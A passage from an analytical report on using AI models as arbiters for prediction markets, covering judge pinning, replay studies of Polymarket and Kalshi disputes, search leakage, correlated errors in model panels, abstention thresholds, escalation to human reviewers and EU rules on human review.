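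Li tested this on the switch between Gemini versions. With 200 labelled items, and one re-scored for every five incoming items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 labelled items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Even the 200-item monitor took a median of about 500 incoming items to detect the switch, and an agent with money would have acted on the verdicts for those items by then. It is therefore much safer to run the whole labelled set before switching when a provider announces a new version.

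A public test set becomes unreliable once authors can study it. They can see which falsehoods the operator tests for and write different ones. The judge's score on the set will then stay high while more false articles get through. New models may also have learned the answers in training. Guo found that Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers from the previous year's conference by title alone, while Opus 4.6 recognised one. An operator can avoid much of this by keeping the set private and adding new items regularly. If the operator also published a hash of the set in advance, and the items once they were retired, outsiders would be able to check the results later.

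### Pinning the judge in advance

Pinning means fixing the model and prompt before anyone stakes money. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes this in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, which ForkLog's *AI Can Democratise Prediction Markets* dates to January 2026. Whoever creates a bet would record the exact model version and prompt on a blockchain. Traders could inspect these, along with the sources the model may consult, before deciding whether to bet. After the event, the recorded model would give the ruling. a16z crypto is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and has a financial interest in the subject. Its newsletter *What happens when markets become computers?* refers to "our investment in Kalshi". Hall works with its research lab and advises start-ups and blockchain projects.

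Hall argues that a judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders who know its faults can allow for them in the price. That protects traders but makes the price less informative. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the pinned judge wrongly rules "no" in a fifth of the cases where it does happen. A contract that pays $1 on "yes" is then worth 48 cents, which would mislead a reader who takes the price as the event's probability. Hall makes the same complaint about today's markets, where prices partly reflect traders' guesses about the rulings a flawed process will produce.

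Pinning also preserves faults in the criteria. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. The contract depended on when a government website showed that the shutdown was over. The website changed a day late, so traders who had picked the right date lost. A pinned model that followed that rule would have given the same result.

Someone writing a false article can test drafts against a pinned judge before publishing. If each draft has a 10% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, a writer who tests ten drafts has a 65% chance of finding one that passes. Hall considers planted news stories and poisoned training data, but not this kind of testing. Keeping the prompt secret would make testing harder, but it would also prevent traders from inspecting the judge, which is much of the reason for pinning it.

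It is also unclear how far pinning a version name keeps a model from changing. Hall says the model's weights are fixed when the market commits to it, but a record on a blockchain can't stop a provider from changing its servers. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI rulings would help only if other people can reproduce them. An open-weight model comes closer to this because anyone can keep a copy and run it again, but authors can also practise on it freely without leaving a trace.

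Providers also retire models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the study's Portuguese and English essays. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so the model judging a bet that runs for several years could easily be retired before the bet ends.

Hall accepts that people would still have to choose the models and decide what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. If they can overrule the model after the event, traders must again predict what those people will do, but if they can't, the wrong side gets paid.

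These problems are easier to manage when each claim has its own pinned judge and a short deadline. The operator can then fix known faults for new claims without changing the terms of old ones, and authors have less time to practise on any one version. The terms also need a fallback in case the model becomes unavailable before the ruling, such as a named replacement, a human jury or the return of everyone's stakes.

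## Replaying settled bets and disputes

Before pinning a model as arbiter, an operator would want to know how it would have ruled on past cases. Researchers can estimate this with a replay. They give the model a question that people bet on and an authority has settled, along with the rules and the evidence available before the ruling, then compare its answer with the ruling. For the article about the bridge, the model would see the council's minutes and the news reports, but not the jurors' decision.

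A replay uses questions that had real money at stake, and the old rulings serve as labels, so no new labeling is needed. But the researcher has to hide an answer that is now public from the agent, and usually has to assume the old ruling was correct.

### Disputed markets on Polymarket

Wen downloaded the records of all 140,582 events on Polymarket in October 2025. Users had disputed 558 of them, and 259 of those had reached a final resolution. Five models with web access answered each of the 259 questions three times, and Wen compared each model's majority answer with the resolution.

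| Model | Agreed with the resolution | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Only four cases separate the top three models, and the sample is so small that DeepSeek's true rate could easily be anywhere from 86% to 93%. GPT-4o Search Preview, a version built for web search, gave the same answer again more often than plain GPT-4o, but its answers matched the resolutions less often.

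Wen doesn't report how many questions resolved Yes and how many No. If 70% resolved the same way, a program that always gave that answer would score within two percentage points of GPT-4o Search Preview.

The 259 markets may also be easier than the word "disputed" suggests. Wen describes the typical history of such a market as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's rules, a market with that history never reaches a vote, because nobody disputed the second proposal. UMA (2025) reports that more than 80% of disputes are about proposals made too early, and in many of those the answer is probably obvious once the event is over. Suppose 207 of the 259 disputes (80%) were about early proposals and DeepSeek got 97% of them right. It would then have needed only 31 of the other 52, or 60%, to reach its total of 232. These proportions are invented, but they show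 why we would learn more about arbiters if the study scored the two groups separately.

### Could the models look up the answer?

Wen told the models to search only for information from before the ruling and describes no other safeguard. A model that finds a news story about the result can copy the ruling without weighing any evidence. The markets also came from all of Polymarket's history, so the models may have learned some of the results in training.

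Setting a date limit in the search engine doesn't reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the pages Google returned for 393 settled forecasting questions when results were limited to pages from before a cutoff. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, it was 55%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains how this happens. Publishers update pages without changing the date on them, sidebars and comments show current news, and the search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared. Articles that turned out to matter may also rank higher than they would have at the time.

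The first of these studies also measured the effect on forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (0 is perfect). With clean documents, the model scored 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. With documents that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the model scored 0.10.

Stricter filters help a lot. *OracleProto* (2026) screens the text of each search result for later information, and an audit of 10,000 results that passed found leaks in 1.37%. But a judge reads several results per question. If it reads ten, and leaks occur independently, it would still see at least one leak on about 13% of questions.

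These tests measure forecasting, so any news from after the cutoff is a leak. But an arbiter is supposed to read reports of the event, so the damaging leaks in a replay are the ruling and comments on it. Nobody knows how many of Wen's cases had such a leak. The model built for web search had the lowest score, which is evidence against widespread copying of rulings. Still, leaks would have tended to raise the agreement rates, so the models might do worse on a live dispute.

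### Agreeing with a vote

Some disputes may have had no right answer. Wen describes a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, which drew more than $200 million in trades. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disagreed about whether that was a suit, and UMA's final ruling was No. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports a similar dispute over whether Polymarket's US site would launch by the end of the year. The company had opened the site to a small group of testers, and token holders had to vote on whether that counted as going "live".

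More evidence wouldn't help a model much with either question, because it would have to predict how the voters read a word. As Oxford Law Blogs explains, the number of tokens a person holds determines the weight of their vote, so the reading with the most tokens behind it wins. UMA says its voters "always converge on the truth", but it offers no independent check, and some voters may have bets on the outcome.

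Even when a question has a right answer, a model's rate of agreement with the vote only loosely indicates how accurate the model is. Suppose the vote is right in 95% of yes-or-no disputes and a model agrees with it in 90%. The model is right 95% of the time if it disagreed with every wrong vote, but only 85% of the time, with three times as many mistakes, if it repeated them all.

### Predicting which markets will end in dispute

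An operator who knew which questions would be disputed could rewrite them, ask for larger bonds or have a person on standby. Wen tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. The test set had 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would score 50%. The prompt included 12 worked examples.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57%, DeepSeek V3.1 54% and Qwen Max 47%. Even Claude's score would be of little use in practice, because far fewer than half of markets end in dispute. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones. At a dispute rate of 1.8%, based on UMA's figures, only about 3% of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

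GPT-4o scored 40% on 1,098 markets, which is too far below 50% to be chance. Reversing all its answers would have given 60%, the best score in the test. This suggests that the rules contain some information about which markets will be disputed, but that GPT-4o interpreted it the wrong way round. Wen concludes that the wording of the rules doesn't play a decisive role in whether a market ends in dispute. That may be right, but the experiment shows only that these models couldn't use the wording well.

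### The same evidence for every judge

In the test on 1,189 Kalshi questions described earlier, Kota dealt with the search problem by giving all three models the same packet of date-filtered sources, though such filters can let later information through. Kota also kept only markets that closed in May 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that a model had learned the outcome in training. Kota compared the models' answers with those of Kalshi's staff, who check official sources, rather than with the result of a token vote.

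DeepSeek V3 answered 82.42% of the questions correctly, OpenAI's model 82.34% and Llama 3.3 70B 81.24%. A program that always answered No would have scored 59%. OpenAI's model is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the abstract and methods but as GPT-4o in the results tables. OpenAI released those two models more than a year apart, so we can't learn much about either from the 82.34% figure. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions.

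Kota compares these scores with 69.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best earlier result on the same collection of questions, and suggests that better retrieval explains part of the gap. A more basic difference is that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced the collection to test forecasts of events the models couldn't yet know about, while Kota's judges had evidence from after most of the events. The judges should therefore have scored higher even if they were weaker models.

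Accuracy varied much more by subject than by model. The combined vote in the table merges the three judges' answers, giving more weight to more confident answers. Both accuracy columns are percentages.

| Subject | Questions | Best single judge | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Sports | 269 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0 | 91.3 |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
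| Politics | 311 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

The best single judge differs from row to row, and Kota picked it after seeing the results, so nobody could have relied on those scores in advance. The figure for companies is also rough, since 50 questions leave a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Even so, accuracy varies enough between types of question that one overall figure is a poor guide to a site with a different mix. At these rates, the combined vote would be right about 88% of the time on a site with 80% sports and 20% crypto questions, and about 71% of the time with those proportions reversed.

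### How the judges went wrong

Kota sorts the errors that single judges make into four types and gives an example of each.

The first is retrieval failure, where the packet lacks the fact needed to answer the question. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him. Several listed other hosts, and all three models took his absence from those lists as a reason to answer No.

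A temporal error is a mistake about how the sources relate to the period in question. In one example, the models had to determine whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would pass 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly noted that a forecast doesn't show the index reached that level, but then answered No, as if the lack of later reports meant it hadn't.

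Hallucination means making something up. One question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, which under its rules meant the word appearing in the lyrics. One model treated "Star" as a performer's name and answered No. The other two wrongly answered that the word wasn't in the lyrics, although the packet had several articles about the lyrics.

Kota uses "shared bias" for cases where every model misreads evidence in the same way. In the example, the question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate's version. All three models accepted these figures but wrongly answered No, because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

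These categories overlap. The Medicaid packet had no report that the bill had passed, and the S&P packet had no prices from the right year, so both errors began with missing evidence, as the Glen Powell error did. A careful person with only those packets couldn't have answered Yes with confidence either. Kota doesn't count how often each type of error occurred, so we can't tell how many a better search would have prevented.

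In all four examples, the models answered No when the truth was Yes, partly because Kota's judges had to choose one or the other. Kota recommends letting them say that the evidence is insufficient. Four examples are not a random sample, and the paper doesn't report how many errors were wrong Yeses and how many were wrong Nos. If every error were a wrong No, the best single judge would have missed 43% of the events that happened. A challenger with this bias would wrongly challenge honest authors who report something first. For example, it would read an accurate article about the bridge, find no other coverage, and stake money that the article was false.

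### Tests by two oracle providers

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4o for Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected the full text of web pages that a search service had cited, and had the model reason before answering. On 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, the system was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics.

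Many of the errors involved time. The system struggled to count events over a period, such as Elon Musk's tweets about Dogecoin in March, and to tell which of two announcements came first. Vass and colleagues point out that journalists rarely report such things, because few readers want to know them. They report that adding explicit dates to the questions improved accuracy, but don't say by how much.

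These scores may overstate how accurate the model would be in ordinary use. Vass and colleagues included only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which probably get more press coverage than most. They don't mention a date limit on the search, so the model may have found pages that reported the result. Kota also notes that they didn't screen out markets the model might have known from training. Even with these possible advantages, GPT-4o got about one question in ten wrong, though it is an old model.

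UMA tested its Optimistic Truth Bot on live markets, which avoids much of the leakage problem because the bot has to answer before the ruling exists. For prices and sports scores, the bot writes a short program that gets the figure directly from a data provider. For everything else, it uses the search service Perplexity, and UMA's software deletes any sentence without a link to a source. A checker then accepts the answer or sends it back with a note on what to fix. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "Too Early", waits five minutes and tries again.

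Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and about 78% in another, and cites a UMA post that contains neither figure. Both figures come from UMA's June 2025 announcement of the bot. Its summary claims "upwards of 90%", but the text gives about 78% across more than 3,000 markets of all types. The bot was right 95% of the time when UMA left out 50-50 and "Too Early" results, 99.3% on sports and asset prices, and 72% on questions about how often someone would say a particular word. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) repeats the 78% and 95% figures and adds that an agent from about a year earlier reached only about 60%.

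The gap between 95% and 78% probably arises because the bot often answered "Too Early" when people were ready to say Yes or No. UMA says that fewer than 2% of proposals end in dispute, so "Too Early" can have been the correct result for only a few markets. If all the bot's correct answers were Yes or No, it gave a Yes or No on about 82% of markets and was right on 95% of those. For an arbiter that can wait, this is a much better record than giving a wrong Yes or No on 22% of markets.

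The bot also had help from the human proposal and the market price. By the time someone proposes an answer, the price usually points strongly to one outcome, and UMA doesn't say how well a program would do by just picking that outcome.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the human record look more certain than it is. It presents the results from Chainlink and UMA beside a 98.2% accuracy figure for human answers, but UMA's 98.2% is the share of proposals that nobody disputed, which isn't an accuracy rate.

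Humans are probably still hard to beat in this role. If 20 of every 1,000 human proposals are wrong, an agent that is right 95% of the time and disputes every proposal it disagrees with would dispute 19 of the wrong ones and 49 of the right ones. Only 28% of its disputes would succeed, and on Polymarket's terms it needs about two-thirds to succeed to break even.

### Newer models and independent answers

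*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and didn't rely on an earlier ruling. Its system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and in January 2026 three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and settled them. The three disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 also answered.

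An expert forecaster then worked through 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The forecaster averaged 13 minutes per question, so the method is practical for a sample of this size. It also checks the answers against evidence rather than a vote.

The four errors were one wrong Yes, one wrong No, and two questions that the system should have cancelled because the sources named in the rules hadn't published the data. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should have been cancelled, and the system cancelled one of them. The Gemini agents never voted to cancel anything. They tended to accept the short extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. A market with this fault would pay one side of a bet when it should have refunded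 both.

These questions were also much easier to settle than disputes. The system started with 14,073 questions and kept only those that its own checkers rated "great" for clarity and "very certainly" resolvable by an agent. A question about a suit would probably have been discarded, so the 95% accuracy is weak evidence of how well an agent would judge disputed cases that reach an arbiter.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and Kota's judges were already small or dated when the study came out. Newer models scored far higher than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, so they would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the Swift album. They may also search better, but a stronger model given Kota's packet on Glen Powell would still have no source that named him.

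Kota saved the evidence packets, so rerunning the test on a new model would be easy. But the questions closed in 2025, and the training data of newer models may include the answers. To test a new model fairly, researchers need to use questions that closed after its training ended, or follow UMA's example and record the model's answers before anyone has ruled.

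## Panels of judges and when to hand a case to a person

Kota's best single judge got more than one in six of the Kalshi questions wrong. An operator who needs greater accuracy could take a vote among several models, or let the models settle only the clear cases and escalate the rest to a person. Kota measured how much a vote helps and estimated what escalation could achieve.

### The jury theorem

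The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose every juror is right with the same probability p, p is above one-half, and the jurors make their mistakes independently. A majority is then right more often than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. For three jurors, the chance of a correct majority is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

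Here p³ is the chance that all three jurors are right, and the rest of the formula is the chance that exactly two are. If each juror is right 82% of the time, a majority vote is right 91% of the time with three jurors and almost 99% with nine. If each juror is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding jurors makes the majority less accurate. For example, three jurors who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

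Kota's three judges were right 82% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 82.93% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence was right 83.43%.

DeepSeek V3 alone scored 82.42%. Kota calls the weighted vote's one-point gain over it statistically significant, but the paper's significance tests compare only the voting and debating panels with each other. As a rough check, the published error rates imply that the majority vote was right on 25 questions that DeepSeek got wrong, and wrong on 19 that DeepSeek got right. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. For the weighted vote, the figure is at least about 6.5%, still above the usual 5% cut-off. Many of the questions also come from the same markets, which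 weakens the evidence further. The panel may be slightly better than its best member, but this test doesn't establish that.

### Judges that fail on the same questions

Voting gained so little because the judges tended to be wrong together. Kota found correlations of 0.529 to 0.689 between two judges' errors, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three judges were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven expected if their errors were independent.

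This can happen even if the judges don't influence one another. Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward, and each judge gets 97% of them right. The other 20% have misleading evidence, and each judge gets only 22% of them right. Each judge is then right 82% of the time overall, and the correlation between their errors is 0.61, even though they err independently within each group. A majority of three scores 82.3%, close to what Kota found. A majority of nine scores 80.6%, worse than one judge alone, because the jury theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate on questions that each judge usually gets wrong.

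Researchers often summarise the problem as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kota's three judges come to about 1.4. However many judges an operator adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r if the average correlation stays the same.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking an article against a source. For AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. RewardBench is the set of answer pairs from the accuracy tests. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

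| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On every dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. The comparison with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's value, because an operator needs labelled cases to find out which judge is best. The errors in unanimous verdicts are more worrying for an arbiter. When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these errors are probably defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the errors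 were just as correlated on RewardBench, where the answers are more definite.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds the same with newer models. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20.

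The three newer models still made the better panel, scoring 93.3% by majority vote compared with 70.5% for the small models. The small models were right 66% of the time on average, so any two of them were both wrong on about 16% of pairs, compared with about 5% for two of the newer models. Correlation shows how much a vote adds to its members' accuracy, so an operator also needs to know how accurate the members are individually.

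Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more varied, but the weak models also make more errors. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five small models had an effective number of 3.8. According to the paper's list of contributions, mixed panels also had the highest majority-vote accuracy, but that holds on only one of its two datasets. On RewardBench, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three newer models alone.

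More sophisticated ways of combining the votes help little. Kohli tried methods that estimate each judge's reliability, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking one model several times helps even less when its answers barely vary. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

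### What happened in the debate

Kota also let the judges debate. Each model answered alone, then read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. This panel scored 76.11%, lower than any of the judges scored alone. Kota attributes the drop to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but wrong model persuades a correct one to change its answer.

The paper's counts rule this out as the main cause. Only 88 of the 3,567 second-round answers differed from the first round, with 45 going from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, while the debating panel got 81 more questions wrong than the voting panel.

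With those revisions undone, OpenAI's model was 75% accurate before the debate began and the other two were 76% accurate, compared with 81% to 82% when the same models worked as single judges. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous verdicts in the voting condition. So almost all of the loss happened before any model read another's argument.

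Kota describes the first round as identical to the voting condition, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The debate prompt includes instructions, missing from the voting prompt, to rely "only" on the supplied evidence and to give detailed step-by-step reasoning. A model that followed the first instruction would have ignored anything useful it remembered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may also have reduced accuracy, as it did for Kohli's panel on MNLI, which fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. It's unclear whether OpenAI's model was GPT-5 Nano or GPT-4o, so the two runs may have used different models, but this can't be the whole explanation because DeepSeek and Llama got worse too. Running the debate's first-round prompt as an ordinary vote would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

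The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether debate harms judges. The second-round prompt told models to change an answer only if they found a concrete error in their earlier analysis, which probably explains why they rarely did. Kota contrasts the result with an experiment by Du and colleagues in which debate raised arithmetic accuracy from about 70% to 95%. It seems plausible that debate works better when one model can demonstrate another's mistake, as in arithmetic, but Kota didn't test that.

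### Settling only the clear cases

Disagreement between judges is still useful as a warning. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is sure enough and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and operators usually have to accept lower coverage to get higher accuracy. The table shows three rules applied to Kota's 1,189 questions.

| Cases settled automatically | Coverage | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 automatic rulings |
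|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.93% | 171 |
| Unanimous verdicts | 82.3% | 88.34% | 117 |
| Unanimous verdicts with high confidence | 47.4% | 97.87% | 21 |

On the 211 questions that split the judges, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time, and it did about equally well whether the judges' average confidence was high or low. When the judges agreed, confidence mattered a great deal. Unanimous verdicts with lower confidence were right 75.42% of the time.

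"High confidence" here means an average of about 0.91 or more, which was the median for the same 1,189 questions. Kota therefore chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same data. The bias from this is probably small, because a median isn't picked for its accuracy. A bigger limitation is that there were only 12 errors in 563 rulings, so the true error rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.7%.

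Sending cases to a person only when the AI judges show uncertainty can't catch the 21 errors that remain in every 1,000 automatic rulings, because the judges showed no uncertainty in those cases. Letting the losing party pay for a human review might catch some of them, because that party may have evidence the judges didn't have.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold can also do well on past cases by luck. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to allow for this. The operator picks a maximum error rate, say 5%, then has the judge rule on a set of labelled cases and records how uncertain it is about each. For every possible threshold, the software counts how many verdicts that threshold would accept and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence, and chooses the loosest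 threshold whose upper limit is no more than 5%.

If the accepted verdicts contain no errors, the number needed, n, must satisfy

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 59 cases. With one error the operator needs 93 accepted cases, and with two errors 124. A 1% target takes 299 cases without a single error. For Kota's 12 errors in 563, the upper limit is about 3.4%, so that rule would meet a 5% target but not a 2% one. Even this assumes that Kota had fixed the threshold in advance and that the questions were independent.

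Badshah and colleagues built a system in which a judge first rules without searching the web. If the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge rules again using the top three results. It abstains if its uncertainty then exceeds a separate threshold. They tested four small open-weight judges on answers to general-knowledge questions from four datasets. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, dataset and answering model.

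The drawback was low coverage. With a 5% target, the system settled 0% to 21% of cases, depending on the combination, and with a 20% target, it settled 14% to 100%. Stronger judges would probably settle more, but an operator who sets a strict target should expect to escalate most cases until tests show otherwise.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that a market may not meet. It assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, which stops being true once authors learn what the judge accepts. The proof covers thresholds fixed beforehand, but the main version of the method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best. The researchers also provide a stricter version that corrects for this. The guarantee applies to the average accepted case, so a system could meet a 5% error target overall while being wrong much more often about one subject. However, the error rate still stayed below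 the target after three months, when the search engine returned many different pages.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) proposes a more informative way to abstain. The judge first produces a shortlist that contains the correct choice with high probability, then picks one only if it can certify that pick as reliable. For an oracle with more than two possible answers, a reviewer might learn that the judge had ruled out "Yes" but couldn't decide between "No" and "Too Early".

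### Escalating to a stronger model

An AI judge can pass uncertain cases to a stronger model before involving a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev, the cheap decision model from the accuracy tests, as the first judge and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. They set the threshold for escalation before testing the system on 1,610 new pairs of answers. The system escalated 31% of the pairs and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of questions that were harder for Jev, the system escalated 74% of cases and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly.

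They also tested how to choose the threshold when an operator has only about 100 labelled cases. Picking the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of being more than two points less accurate than GPT-6. A rule that allowed for bad luck, as the upper limit above does, cut that risk to about 5%.

However, Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. In those cases, 7.9% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. An author who wanted to avoid review could therefore try to make a false article look thorough.

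In another test, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 had to spot fabricated claims in 200 general responses without any source text. The judges matched the human labels 53.5% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, so a confidence threshold would be little help. An agent that reads about the bridge without finding the council's minutes is in a similar position, so an operator should probably escalate any case without independent evidence, however confident the judge is.

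A stronger model may also repeat the first judge's most confident mistakes. Jev gave a probability of 1 to its verdict on 2,332 items, and about 50 of those verdicts disagreed with the label. On all but two of the 2,332 items, GPT-6 and Jev either both agreed with the label or both disagreed with it. Some of the labels they disagreed with are probably wrong, but where the labels are right, escalating to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of Jev's mistakes.

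### Whether the human reviewer adds accuracy

Kota treats human arbitration as more accurate than the panel but didn't test it on the escalated questions. If the panel decides only the questions on which it is confident and unanimous, 626 questions go to a person. The panel's majority was right on 69.5% of those, so a reviewer would have to be right more often than that to improve accuracy. A reviewer who was right on 90% of them would raise the whole system's accuracy to 93.7%.

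That calculation assumes reviewers reach their own verdicts. Suppose the same reviewer instead accepts the panel's verdict unchecked on a random half of the escalated questions. Accuracy on those 626 questions drops to about 80%, and the accuracy of the whole system drops to 88.3%. Half of the benefit would be lost, though the process would still take most of the human effort.

Some evidence suggests that people do defer in this way. Kota cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that showing people an AI's explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The person and the AI together were no more accurate with explanations than with a confidence score. Giving reviewers the panel's reasoning could therefore make their rulings less independent.

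It is sensible to give the reviewer the content, the rules and the evidence, and to show the panel's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a ruling. Li and colleagues used blinded human reviewers to check disputed benchmark labels. On 69 disputed JudgeBench items, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. On a sample of 240 factual answers, they found that 28 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors were mistakes in the original labels. These reviewers weren't settling live disputes, but they clearly did more than approve what they were shown.

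People may also make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human votes are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three language datasets, about twice the figure for the nine models. Kohli treats all human labellers as interchangeable, so the estimate would miss errors that particular groups of people share.

Reviewers also need enough time. Kota's strictest rule would send 526 of every 1,000 questions to a person. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study averaged 13 minutes per question. At that pace, 526 questions would take about 114 hours, and disputed cases would probably take longer. A reviewer with a long queue has a reason to accept the panel's answer. Operators could check for this by slipping in a few cases where they know the panel is wrong and counting how many the reviewer overturns. They could also send a random sample of the confident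 verdicts for review, which would reveal errors that the panel never flagged and supply new labels for resetting the threshold.

In disputes like the one over Zelenskyy's suit, a human reviewer may be no more accurate than a model, but can still give the losing side a hearing and take responsibility for the ruling.

### Where EU law requires a person

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about certain decisions, including removing a post, suspending an account or restricting a user's ability to earn money from content. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform must not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A model may therefore make the original decision alone, but a person must be involved in deciding any complaint about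 it. The Act generally exempts micro and small enterprises from this rule.

A service like Truth Post could fall under Article 20 if it is large enough and has an identifiable company behind it, because it publishes users' articles and penalises authors whose articles fail. Article 20 probably doesn't cover a ruling that only settles who won a bet.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the EU adopted it in 2016, applies more widely. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, put their case and contest the decision.

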